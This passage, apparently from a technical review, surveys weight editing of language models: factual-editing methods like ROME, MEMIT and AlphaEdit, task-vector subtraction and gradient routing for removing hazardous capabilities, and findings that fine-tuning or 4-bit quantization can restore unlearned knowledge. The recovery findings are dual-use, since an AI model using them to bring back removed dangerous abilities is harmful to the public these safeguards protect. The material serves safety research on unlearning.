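Results from larger models are less favourable to VPD. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed one matrix in each of three language models. Their own method, ASPD, links each rank-one part to a feature in the model's activations and trains the active parts to reproduce the matrix's output. It drops the requirements that the parts sum to the weights and that unimportant parts be removable in any combination. In the researchers' tests, these two requirements had mixed effects on VPD and generally made transcoders worse.

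Each edit deleted the parts with the largest estimated effect on a target feature. Its score is the change in that feature divided by the change in all the others. The table divides this score by the score for deleting the same number of randomly chosen parts, so a value below 1 is worse than random.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder, with its units treated as weight parts | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
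| VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

So parts that don't have to sum to the weights gave more precise edits than parts that do. When the researchers targeted up to 50 features at once, VPD again scored below 1 in all three models.

The test suits the other two methods better because it measures features at the output of the decomposed matrix. ASPD and transcoders are trained to reproduce that output, while VPD is trained to preserve the model's final output. The VPD runs may also have gone wrong. In an odd-one-out test of interpretability, VPD's parts scored 0.20 on Gemma and 0.22 on Qwen, where chance is 0.20, although they had roughly matched transcoder units in the four-layer model. If VPD failed to find meaningful parts in the larger models, its poor edits there are weak evidence about whether a successful decomposition would have independent parts.

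## Do many small factual edits add up?

Factual editing uses rank-one weight changes, like the emoticon edit, to correct facts that a model gets wrong, often thousands at a time. Solving for all the edits in one calculation works well for up to 10,000 facts. Making the edits one after another usually damages the model, because each edit slightly changes the output on other facts and these errors accumulate.

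### Treating a layer as a memory

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the part of GPT-2 XL that recalls facts. They scrambled the subject's name in a prompt, then restored one internal state at a time to see which brought back the right answer. States in the middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject's name mattered most.

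Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix W of such a layer as a linear memory. The layer's internal activation for "Space Needle" is a key k, and the output Wk is a value that carries what the model knows about the Space Needle. To move it to Paris, ROME averages the key over 50 short random prefixes and uses gradient descent to find a value v that makes the model answer "Paris". The residual r = v − Wk is the change that the layer's output needs, and the new matrix is

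W′ = W + r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

C is the sum of kkᵀ over keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. Of all the updates that do this, the ROME update changes the outputs for the sampled keys the least.

MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, handles many facts at once. With the new keys as the columns of K and their residuals as the columns of R, the update to a layer is

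Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹,

where C₀ is C rescaled to set how much the old facts count. This minimises the squared error on the new facts plus the squared change on the old ones, so it usually misses each new target slightly.

### Two facts with overlapping keys

Suppose C is the identity matrix, and two facts have keys of length 1 with cosine similarity c. Computed separately on the original weights, ROME's updates are r₁k₁ᵀ and r₂k₂ᵀ. After adding both, the output on the first key is

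(W + r₁k₁ᵀ + r₂k₂ᵀ)k₁ = Wk₁ + r₁ + c r₂ = v₁ + c r₂.

The layer's output for the first fact misses its target by c r₂, and its output for the second misses by c r₁. These errors are a failure of locality, since each edit also changes the output for the other fact. The edits don't interact, because the layer's output is linear in W. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) extends this kind of calculation to long series of edits and shows that the interference disappears if the facts' representations are orthogonal.

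Even small overlaps matter when there are many edits. If the overlaps are all 0.05 and the residuals have equal lengths and unrelated directions, 1,000 other edits produce an error about 1.6 times as long as the intended change.

Solving for both facts together removes the error. The smallest update that satisfies Δk₁ = r₁ and Δk₂ = r₂ is

Δ = [(r₁ − c r₂)k₁ᵀ + (r₂ − c r₁)k₂ᵀ] / (1 − c²).

Each term subtracts what the other will add. The denominator is close to zero when the two keys are nearly identical, so giving such keys different targets requires a very large update. For any number of linearly independent keys and a general C, the exact solution is R(KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹.

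MEMIT fits the edits only approximately, so a joint update reduces the interference between them but doesn't remove it. If C₀ is the identity and c is 0.5, two separate MEMIT updates change the first output by 0.5r₁ + 0.25r₂, while the joint update changes it by 0.47r₁ + 0.13r₂, with about half the interference. The difference between the exact and approximate solutions seems to matter little in practice. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) reports that exact constraints gave results very similar to MEMIT's for batches of up to 10,000 facts.

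### Why the interference comes back

The joint solution assumes that the keys stay fixed, but MEMIT edits several layers. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, it edits layers 3 to 8. The first supplies a sixth of the required change, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on. Editing layer 3 changes the keys that reach layer 4. If a key moves from k to k + d and the later layer's own update is Δ, that layer's output becomes

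(W + Δ)(k + d) = Wk + Wd + Δk + Δd.

The last term appears only when both layers change, so it is an interaction between them. MEMIT recomputes the activations after editing each layer, which corrects the keys for the current batch, but keys saved from earlier batches still go out of date.

Later edits also reintroduce the overlap error. Suppose an engineer makes the first edit and then computes the second on the edited weights. The second residual is now r₂ − c r₁, so the second fact is exactly right, but the first is off by c(r₂ − c r₁). Many editing methods reduce this error by adding the keys of earlier edits to the matrix they invert, which penalises changes to the layer's output on those keys.

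Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, prove limits on how large the weights can grow under each approach. The limit rises in proportion to the number of edits if the editor ignores earlier ones, and with the logarithm of that number if the editor penalises changes to earlier keys. It stays constant for the joint solution. To show that these limits are tight, they give an example in which W is a single number, C₀ is 1, and every edit has a key of 1 and the same residual r. After 10,000 edits, the total change is 5,000r if the editor ignores history, about 8.8r with the penalty, and just under r with the joint solution.

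The first two overshoot because they keep adding r after earlier edits have already supplied it. If the targets stayed fixed and the editor measured each residual on the current weights, the version with the penalty would match the joint solution exactly, so the logarithmic growth is a worst case.

### How many edits before a model breaks?

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues tested ROME and MEMIT on GPT-J with CounterFact, a set of false facts to insert. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one. ROME, applied one fact at a time, worked well up to 10 edits and began to degrade at 32. After 10,000 edits it succeeded on 50.2 per cent, about the same as random guessing. MEMIT inserted all 10,000 together and succeeded on 98.9 per cent, but the model's score on related facts that should have stayed the same fell from 83.5 to 73.7.

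They also mixed two kinds of fact in one batch. With up to 700 facts, the mixed batches scored close to the average of the two kinds edited separately, so mixing them neither helped nor hurt much.

Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time. Sequential MEMIT had failed by about 2,000 edits, both at recalling the new facts and at judging the sentiment of film reviews. Batch MEMIT still worked at 10,000. They then derived a sequential method that reproduces the joint solution after every edit. On Qwen3-8B, it gave these results:

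| Measure on CounterFact edits | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| New answer to the original prompt | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| New answer to a paraphrase | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 72.5% | 70.5% |

Even without collapse, the edits often failed to generalize. After 1,000 edits, only about half of the paraphrased prompts produced the new answer. The calculation is also sensitive to rounding. An algebraically identical version that updates the inverse matrix step by step succeeded on only 81.2 per cent of the original prompts after 10,000 edits.

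These experiments treated each layer's edits as a separate problem. When Liu and colleagues used MEMIT's multi-layer procedure, in which edits to earlier layers change the keys in later layers, their sequential method succeeded on 89.7 per cent of edits and the batch method on 92.1 per cent. Computing each new target on the current model raised the sequential method's success rate to 93.8 per cent. Interaction between layers seems to have been a much smaller problem here than interference between successive edits.

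Sequential editing may collapse abruptly because larger weights can produce larger keys and residuals, which lead to larger updates that increase the weights further. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, the weights grew sharply at around 6,000 edits, just as editing success and sentiment accuracy fell. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* that repeated edits disrupt the strongest singular directions of the weight matrices, and that this disruption closely tracks the loss of general ability. Their method, which protects those directions, preserved much more of the models' ability in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

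Even that is small compared with the rate at which facts change. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of more than 500,000 question-answer pairs built from real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts.

### Projecting edits away from old knowledge

AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, introduced, tries to leave old facts completely unchanged. It finds directions that the keys of preserved facts do not use and confines every update to them. If K₀ holds the preserved keys and P projects onto the unused directions, then PK₀ = 0, and so

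(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

For example, suppose the only preserved key is (1, 0) and a new fact has the key (0.6, 0.8). The ordinary update, r times (0.6, 0.8), would shift the old fact's output by 0.6r. AlphaEdit can use only the second coordinate. An update of r times (0, 1.25) changes the new fact's output by exactly r and leaves the old fact's output unchanged, but it is 25 per cent longer than the ordinary update. If the new key were (0.995, 0.1), an exact update would be ten times as long as the ordinary one.

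For a real model, the projection is approximate. Fang and colleagues estimated the preserved keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Keys in Llama-3-8B have only 14,336 entries, so a sample this large will normally leave no direction completely unused. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is below 0.01. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured how much 2,000 edits changed the layer's output on preserved keys in Llama-3-8B. With AlphaEdit, the change grew as edits accumulated and was often larger than with MEMIT.

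AlphaEdit still did much better than MEMIT in the original tests. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9 per cent of them and MEMIT on 65.7 per cent. General ability held up through 3,000 edits. But the score on related facts fell from 89.5 to 67.9, so the projection did not protect all of these facts.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the editing success at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000:

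| Model | Success before editing (%) | 2,000 edits (%) | 5,000 edits (%) | 10,000 edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| GPT2-XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |

A score near 50 is no better than chance. GPT-J's return to 97.8 is hard to explain if damage only accumulates, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it is an artefact of the evaluation, so I would not treat 5,000 edits as a precise limit. The general benchmarks give clearer evidence of damage. Over the 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B's score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 on MMLU and from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on a reading test. Its score on XSTest, which checks that a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound unsafe, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits, even though none of the edits concerned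 refusal.

Liu and colleagues saw AlphaEdit fail sooner, after about 2,000 edits, but they edited one fact at a time. In batches of 100, 2,000 edits require only 20 updates, and each update accounts for the overlaps among the facts in its batch. Published limits on the number of edits therefore mean little without the batch size.

The results also depend on the model:

- Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. They suspect that Gemma-2 fails because it normalises the feed-forward layer's output before adding it to the network's state, which rescales the edit.
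- *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports near-zero success for sequential AlphaEdit on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B, whatever the hyperparameters.
- In *Moir* (2026), AlphaEdit's effect on Qwen3 depended on which text supplied the preserved keys. With Wikipedia text, scores on school maths and programming fell to nearly zero. With keys from the paper's own method, they stayed near their original level.

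The Qwen3 result is a reason for caution in relying on the projection, since a sample of encyclopaedia text may not cover the keys a model uses for maths or code.

### Success when the model writes its own answer

Most of these success rates come from comparing probabilities, which is an easier test to pass than writing the right answer. Many editing studies also use teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens while the model predicts each later one. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the model receives "Horacio" before predicting "Coppola", even if it would have started with another name. The usual procedure also cuts the output to the length of the correct answer, which hides any errors that follow.

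Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, let edited models generate answers freely and used another language model to judge them. They made each edit separately on a fresh copy of the model. For Llama-3-8B, the success rates were:

| Questions | ROME, standard scoring | ROME, free generation | MEMIT, standard scoring | MEMIT, free generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 99.6% | 82.0% | 98.2% | 80.3% |
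| CounterFact | 99.9% | 87.7% | 99.8% | 88.2% |
| QAEdit | 98.7% | 69.1% | 96.7% | 64.9% |

QAEdit is the study's own set of questions, taken from ordinary question-answering benchmarks. Across six methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat, average success on it was 38.5 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier studies. Two methods that store edits in added components lower this average, with success rates of 1.2 and 21.6 per cent, so standard scoring overstates the success of ROME and MEMIT by less than these averages suggest. Sequential editing did much worse, with average success of only about 10 per cent after 1,000 edits.

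Suresh and Hariharan also found that models edited with AlphaEdit wrote incoherent text despite high probability scores. Part of the cause was a fault in the text-generation code, which also affected unedited models. Replacing that code brought the unedited models' scores closer to the published ones but did not fix the edited models. They could not tell whether the editing or the remaining code was responsible.

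A correct answer can also come from a shortcut. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) added negated questions and fact-checking tasks, and found that even leading methods often succeed without integrating the new fact into the model's existing knowledge. ROME's design may encourage such shortcuts, because its key identifies only the subject. An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris changes the layer's output whenever the Space Needle is mentioned, even if the question is about its height.

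## Can a dangerous capability be removed by subtracting a task vector?

Subtracting a task vector usually makes a model worse at the unwanted task, but it rarely removes the ability completely, and it tends to damage closely related abilities too. Factual editing needs a list of facts to change, and nobody could list every fact and skill that goes into designing a pathogen. Task negation avoids this problem by leaving it to fine-tuning to find the relevant weights. An engineer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted material, takes the task vector v, and builds a new model with weights

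θ₀ − λv,

where λ is a positive number that sets the strength.

In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments and subtracted the resulting task vector. This cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts each token, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. The test measured only how often the model wrote toxic text, so it doesn't show whether the model lost the ability to write it.

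The method is appealing partly because it is stable. The main alternative, gradient ascent, trains the model to predict the unwanted text as badly as possible. There is no limit to how badly a model can predict, so this training can ruin the model. Fine-tuning on the same text settles, so v stays a reasonable size. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes a proof that the task-vector method converges, but it also warns that the damage accumulates when an engineer subtracts one vector after another.

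### Two assumptions behind the minus sign

Subtracting a task vector from a base model that already has the capability produces weights that fine-tuning never reached. This works only if fine-tuning changes the weights that store the capability, and if reversing that change reverses its effect.

A model can satisfy the second condition and fail the first. Suppose the output is a stored value of 4 times a gate of 0.5, which gives 2. The output is eight times as sensitive to the gate as to the stored value, so fine-tuning to increase it will mostly change the gate. Say fine-tuning raises the gate to 1 and the output to 4. Subtracting this change from the original model lowers the gate to 0 and the output to 0. The output falls by 2, exactly as much as fine-tuning raised it, and the ability seems to be gone. But the stored value is still 4, and any later training that reopens the gate will bring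 the ability back.

### Measuring whether the effect reverses

The condition about reversal is easy to test. In the second-order expansion of an output f, reversing v flips the sign of the gradient term but not of the curvature term, ½vᵀHv. The effects of adding and subtracting v therefore sum to

f(θ₀ + v) + f(θ₀ − v) − 2f(θ₀) ≈ vᵀHv.

The third-order terms also cancel, so the error is only fourth-order. This sum is the single-change nonlinearity that matters for negation. Measuring it takes three models, and the engineer already has two of them.

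Suppose adding v raises the logit of a dangerous answer by 4, and subtracting it lowers the logit by 1. The two changes sum to 3, so curvature has cancelled much of the drop of 4 that an engineer would have predicted from the fine-tuned model alone. The sum is best computed separately for each prompt, because positive and negative values can cancel in an average.

The sum can be zero even when the output is not linear. For example, if the output is w³ and w starts at 0, adding 1 and subtracting 1 have exactly opposite effects, but doubling the step multiplies the effect by eight. The test also does not show where the model stores the ability, and the gate example passes the test.

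Kim, Han and Choe (2025) did not run this test in *NegMerge*, but their results for the smallest CLIP model allow a rough version of it. For each dataset, they averaged the task vectors from many fine-tuning runs, then added or subtracted the average. The last two columns come from a separate calculation.

| Dataset | Base accuracy | After adding | After subtracting | Log-odds change, adding | Log-odds change, subtracting |
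|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car models | 59.6% | 87.2% | 31.7% | +1.53 | −1.16 |
| Textures | 43.9% | 79.0% | 29.6% | +1.57 | −0.62 |
| Scenes | 63.3% | 76.0% | 51.4% | +0.61 | −0.49 |

Subtraction had a smaller effect than addition in every case, and less than half the effect for textures. This evidence is only suggestive, because the vectors may have been added and subtracted at different strengths, and the log-odds of average accuracy are a crude substitute for logits.

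Subtracting a task vector more clearly fails to reverse its effect on other tasks. Adding the car vector lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a general set of photographs, from 66.7 to 55.3 per cent, and subtracting it also lowered accuracy, from 63.3 to 60.4 per cent on what seems to be a different sample of images. A well-trained model is close to a minimum of its loss on general data, where the gradient is nearly zero, so the curvature term ½vᵀHv dominates and a step in either direction is likely to raise that loss.

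### How the tasks are related

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, prove conditions under which adding or subtracting task vectors works in a simplified transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each task is to decide which of two opposite patterns is more common in the input. The overlap between two tasks' patterns, α, runs from −1 to 1. It is positive for aligned tasks, where learning one helps with the other, and negative for contradictory ones. The edited model is the base model plus v₁ plus λv₂, where v₁ and v₂ are the two tasks' vectors, so a negative λ subtracts the second.

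| Tasks | The model can do both if | The model can do only the first if |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (α = 0) | λ is at least about 1 | λ is zero or negative |
| Aligned (α > 0) | λ is at least about 1 − α | λ is zero or slightly positive, and α is not close to 1 |
| Contradictory (α < 0) | No suitable λ | λ is negative, up to a size of order 1/α² |

In every case where negation works, the bound on the first task's error grows in proportion to the size of λ.

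In these theorems, "unlearning" requires only that the final model do badly on the second task, and the base model starts from random weights. For unrelated tasks, λ = 0 is therefore enough, so a model that never learned the second task counts as having unlearned it. The theorems are useful for showing when subtracting a vector leaves performance on the first task intact, but they do not cover removing one ability from a model that has both.

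Li and colleagues checked the pattern with an image model that had to tell odd digits from even ones. In the first task, 95 per cent of odd digits were red and 95 per cent of even digits were green. They changed the colours in the second task to make it unrelated to the first, aligned with it or contradictory to it, and picked the λ that gave the largest gap in accuracy between the two tasks.

| Second task | Best λ | Accuracy on the task to keep | Accuracy on the task to remove |
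|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | −0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Aligned | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Contradictory | −1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |

For aligned tasks, the best choice was to subtract nothing. In the other two rows, the edited models' apparent successes may have come from relying on colour. A model that ignored the digit's shape and looked only at its colour would score 95 per cent on the first task and 50, 90 and 5 per cent on the three versions of the second, almost exactly the measured figures. The 5 per cent is also poor evidence of forgetting, since anyone who reversed the model's answers would be right 95 per cent of the time.

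A linear model shows why alignment between task vectors makes it hard to remove one capability without damaging another. Suppose the model's weights are the sum of two vectors of length 1, one for each task, with cosine similarity α, and its score on a task is the dot product of the weights with that task's vector. Both scores start at 1 + α. Subtracting 1 + α times the unwanted task's vector reduces the unwanted score to zero and the other to 1 − α², which is 1 − α times its original value. The model keeps 80 per cent of the useful score if α is 0.2, but only 20 per cent if α is 0.8. Effects in this model add and reverse exactly, so the damage comes entirely from a lack of locality, meaning that subtracting one task's vector also changes the score on the other task.

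### Subtracting one book and losing another

Li and colleagues also tested negation on Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on the first two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice* together, then subtracted a task vector for the first Harry Potter book alone. They then measured how much of each book's wording the model still reproduced.

| Book | Alignment with the first Harry Potter book | Drop in score, full task vector | Drop in score, LoRA |
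|---|---|---|---|
| First Harry Potter | – | 37% | 36% |
| Second Harry Potter | 0.50 | 35% | 24% |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 0.24 | 15% | 14% |

Subtracting the full task vector caused nearly as large a drop on the second Harry Potter book as on the target. The drop on *Pride and Prejudice* was smaller, but 15 per cent is not negligible for a novel by another author from another century. The order of the drops matches the theory's prediction, though three books are too few to establish how damage depends on alignment.

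Dangerous knowledge is often closely related to useful knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) points out that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop biological weapons. If an engineer subtracts a vector trained on weapons-related virology, the model's ability to help with vaccine research is likely to suffer first. General benchmarks contain little virology and could easily miss this damage, so the engineer should test the most closely related useful subjects directly.

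### What plain negation leaves behind

Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, an early study of language models, that simply subtracting a task vector did not remove all the harmful knowledge. They fine-tuned three models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters on harmful questions and answers, subtracted the task vectors, and used GPT-4 to judge the results.

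Their remedy keeps the subtraction but changes the fine-tuning. It adds harmful answers paired with the wrong questions, so that the vector covers more kinds of harm. It also rewards the fine-tuned model for differing from the original on normal prompts, on the theory that subtracting this difference will protect normal behaviour. For Llama-2-7B, the harmful rate was 10 to 19 times lower than with methods, including plain negation, that kept the model similarly useful.

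The result is impressive, but the reasoning about normal prompts is doubtful. The measure of difference is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero at the original model and positive on either side. To second order, subtracting v therefore causes as much divergence on normal prompts as adding it. The change might still be harmless, but subtracting v doesn't guarantee that.

Plain negation also performs poorly in newer comparisons. *From Facts to Personas* (2026) tries to make Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B forget how to play certain characters. Subtracting task vectors barely suppressed the unwanted roles and still disturbed the others. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) covers several methods, including task vectors, and finds that they tend either to destroy too much or to leave knowledge that returns when a prompt emphasises the right keywords.

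### Which task vector to subtract

Fine-tuning on the same data with different settings gives different task vectors. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, the accuracy that remained on the unwanted task after subtraction varied by up to 15 percentage points with the settings. Engineers normally train many versions and keep the best, but NegMerge combines all 10 to 30 task vectors. It averages the changes to each weight, but sets the result to zero unless they all have the same sign. For example, changes of +0.3, +0.1 and +0.2 become +0.2, but if the second change were −0.1, the result would be 0.

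The table shows average accuracy over eight image datasets for the smallest CLIP model. Each method used the strongest subtraction that kept at least 95 per cent of the model's ImageNet accuracy on held-out data.

| What was subtracted | Accuracy to remove (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.1 | 63.3 |
| Best single task vector | 23.6 | 60.6 |
| NegMerge | 20.8 | 60.4 |
| Best single task vector, tangent-space training | 8.9 | 60.2 |
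| NegMerge, tangent-space training | 8.0 | 60.6 |

NegMerge helps a little, and it changes only 5 to 10 per cent of the weights. Kim and colleagues think the weights that matter for the unwanted task are those whose changes have the same sign in every vector. With 30 vectors, such agreement is certainly not chance, since random signs would almost never all match. But the discarded weights matter too. On car models, subtracting only the changes with conflicting signs still lowered accuracy from 59.6 to 40.2 per cent, while subtracting only the changes that agreed lowered it to 27.4 per cent.

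The tangent-space training of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues made a far bigger difference, cutting the remaining accuracy from 23.6 to 8.9 per cent with the same loss of accuracy on ImageNet. In a linearised network, vᵀHv is zero, so subtracting the task vector exactly reverses the change that adding it makes to each logit. The result therefore suggests that curvature is a large part of what weakens ordinary negation, but it isn't conclusive, because tangent-space training also improves locality.

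All these methods need a fine-tuning run on the unwanted material. *Unmerge* (2026) proposes using the fine-tuned model itself to learn which part to subtract, without first training a separate vector on the data to forget.

### Training a model so that deletion works

The alternative is to decide before training which part of the network an engineer may later delete, and to train the rest to work without it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) do this in *Gradient Routing* by controlling which weights each piece of text can update. They add neurons to some layers, block or reduce updates to the original neurons in those layers when training on the unwanted text, and delete the added neurons when training ends. A brief round of training on ordinary text then repairs any damage.

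Routing a few examples to one part of a model can also draw much related material there. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one coordinate of a model's internal state, the words most closely tied to that coordinate came to include Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. This effect, which they call absorption, matters because nobody can label every dangerous document in a training set. If the part set aside for virology already handles virology, unlabelled virology text will mostly update that part too.

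Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project from Anthropic's fellows programme, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It reserves some attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer and treats three kinds of text differently:

- On text labelled as unwanted, the whole network runs, but only the reserved weights update.
- On text labelled as safe, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work alone.
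- On unlabelled text, the whole network runs and every weight updates.

Deletion permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The resulting network, unlike θ₀ − λv, was already used during training, so its good behaviour on safe text doesn't depend on additivity or on the assumption that subtracting a vector reverses its effect.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology, the subject of 3.7 per cent of the text. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer for biology. For comparison, they trained models on text without the biology articles (the weak filter) and on text that also lacked the medicine, chemistry and environment articles (the strict filter). The table gives the compute penalty, which is how much less compute an ordinary model would need to do equally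 well. At a penalty of 99 per cent, it would need 1 per cent as much.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |

Masking removed slightly more biology than even the strict filter and kept more of the neighbouring subjects. The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on general topics because they used the freed training steps for those topics. Undoing the removal took seven times as much further training as it did with a standard unlearning method.

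The method works well even when some labels are missing. In a smaller test, the researchers trained a model on English and Spanish stories, with 20 per cent of the Spanish text unlabelled, and then removed its Spanish ability. Afterwards, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 0.7 per cent of that unlabelled text. This leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

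Even before deletion, the Wikipedia model had an 85 per cent compute penalty on biology, because so few weights could learn from the labelled articles. A developer who wanted a full version for vetted biologists and a restricted one for everyone else would therefore get a poor full version. Looser masking with more reserved neurons reduced the penalty before deletion to 30 per cent, but the penalty after deletion was then 88 per cent, lower than with either filter.

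Roland and colleagues designed their method, GRAM, for this kind of tiered access. Each layer has a large core module and a small extra module for each restricted subject, and the layer's output is the sum of the active modules' outputs. Training on virology text always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time. Training on ordinary text occasionally switches on a random extra module so that the core learns to work with or without it.

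A GRAM model with 800 million parameters had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. It roughly matched five separate models trained on filtered data, using a fifth of their total training compute. In runs from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, larger restricted models fell further behind on the removed subjects. When half of the training text had no labels, a GRAM model without the relevant module did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model would with 60 per cent of the training compute. A model trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary model would with 85 per cent.

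With complete labels, a much simpler approach did about as well. Roland and colleagues trained a base model on filtered text, froze it, and trained a LoRA adapter for each restricted subject. Leaving out an adapter restores the filtered base exactly. But performance generally fell when they summed several adapters, while GRAM's modules worked together without loss, even though they were never all active at once during training. The researchers do not yet know why.

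Most of these methods have to start with pre-training, so they cannot help with existing models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the idea to fine-tuning adapters on frozen pre-trained models of up to 32 billion parameters. Deleting such an adapter can remove behaviour the model learned during that fine-tuning, but not knowledge already in the frozen weights.

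Developers must also choose the restricted subjects in advance. Nobody has shown that the separation lasts through the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible with any method when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

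## Does a removed capability stay removed when the model is changed again?

A removed capability often returns when the model is changed again. A short round of further training, or just storing the weights at lower precision, can bring back much of what unlearning seemed to remove. Evaluators usually test an edited model as it stands, but anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them, compress them or merge them with another model. Whether the edit survives depends on how it interacts with these later changes.

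Write e for the weight change that removes an ability, d for a later weight change, and f for the model's score on that ability. Then

f(θ₀ + e + d) = f(θ₀ + e) + [f(θ₀ + d) − f(θ₀)] + interaction.

Suppose an edit lowers a model's score on hazardous questions from 80 to 30, and a later change would have left the original model at 80. If the effects add, the edited model stays at 30 after the later change. If its score climbs to 75, the interaction is +45. Testing the edited model before the later change gives its score of 30, but can't establish the later change's effect on the original model or the interaction.

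The formula treats d as fixed, but real changes depend on the weights they start from. Fine-tuning an edited model may move its weights back towards θ₀, which can restore the ability even in a network where all effects add. This is a particular risk when the edit closes a gate but leaves the stored knowledge in place, as some task-vector subtractions do.

### Rounding can undo an edit

Quantization makes a model smaller and cheaper to run by rounding each weight to one of a few levels (16 at 4 bits). In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that quantization can reverse unlearning. In one experiment, they took a model that had learned a set of BBC news articles and trained it to predict those articles badly, while training it normally on text it should remember. The table shows how closely the model's answers to questions about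 the articles matched the correct ones, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 54.4 |
| After unlearning | 28.9 | 50.1 |
| Trained without the articles | 33.1 | 36.0 |

Rounding lowers the original model's score by 9.5 points, so if the effects were additive, the unlearned model would score 19.4 after rounding. It scores 50.1, an interaction of about 31 points. The third row shows that rounding does not create this knowledge in a model that never had it. Zhang and colleagues report that, averaged across the methods that try to protect other abilities, unlearned models kept 21 per cent of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent at 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits changed little.

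Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the edits are too small to survive rounding. If the largest weight in a block is 200, the 4-bit levels are 25 apart, and every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. At 8 bits the levels are only about 1.6 apart. Unlearning methods make small changes to avoid harming other abilities, so most weights round to the same level as before the edit. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same account. The explanation also fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that rounding reversed the edit's side effects. After rounding, the unlearned model's score on text it was supposed to keep rose from 34.2 to 47.7, close to the rounded original's 48.2.

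Rounding probably makes a small edit sparser and noisier, much as DARE does to a task vector, rather than simply deleting it. If the weights lie evenly within their rounding intervals, an edit that moves every weight by 1 per cent of a step pushes about 1 per cent of them into the next interval. Each of those weights moves by a whole step, so the average change stays the same. An edit spread over billions of weights could survive this fairly well if the network's output were linear in its weights.

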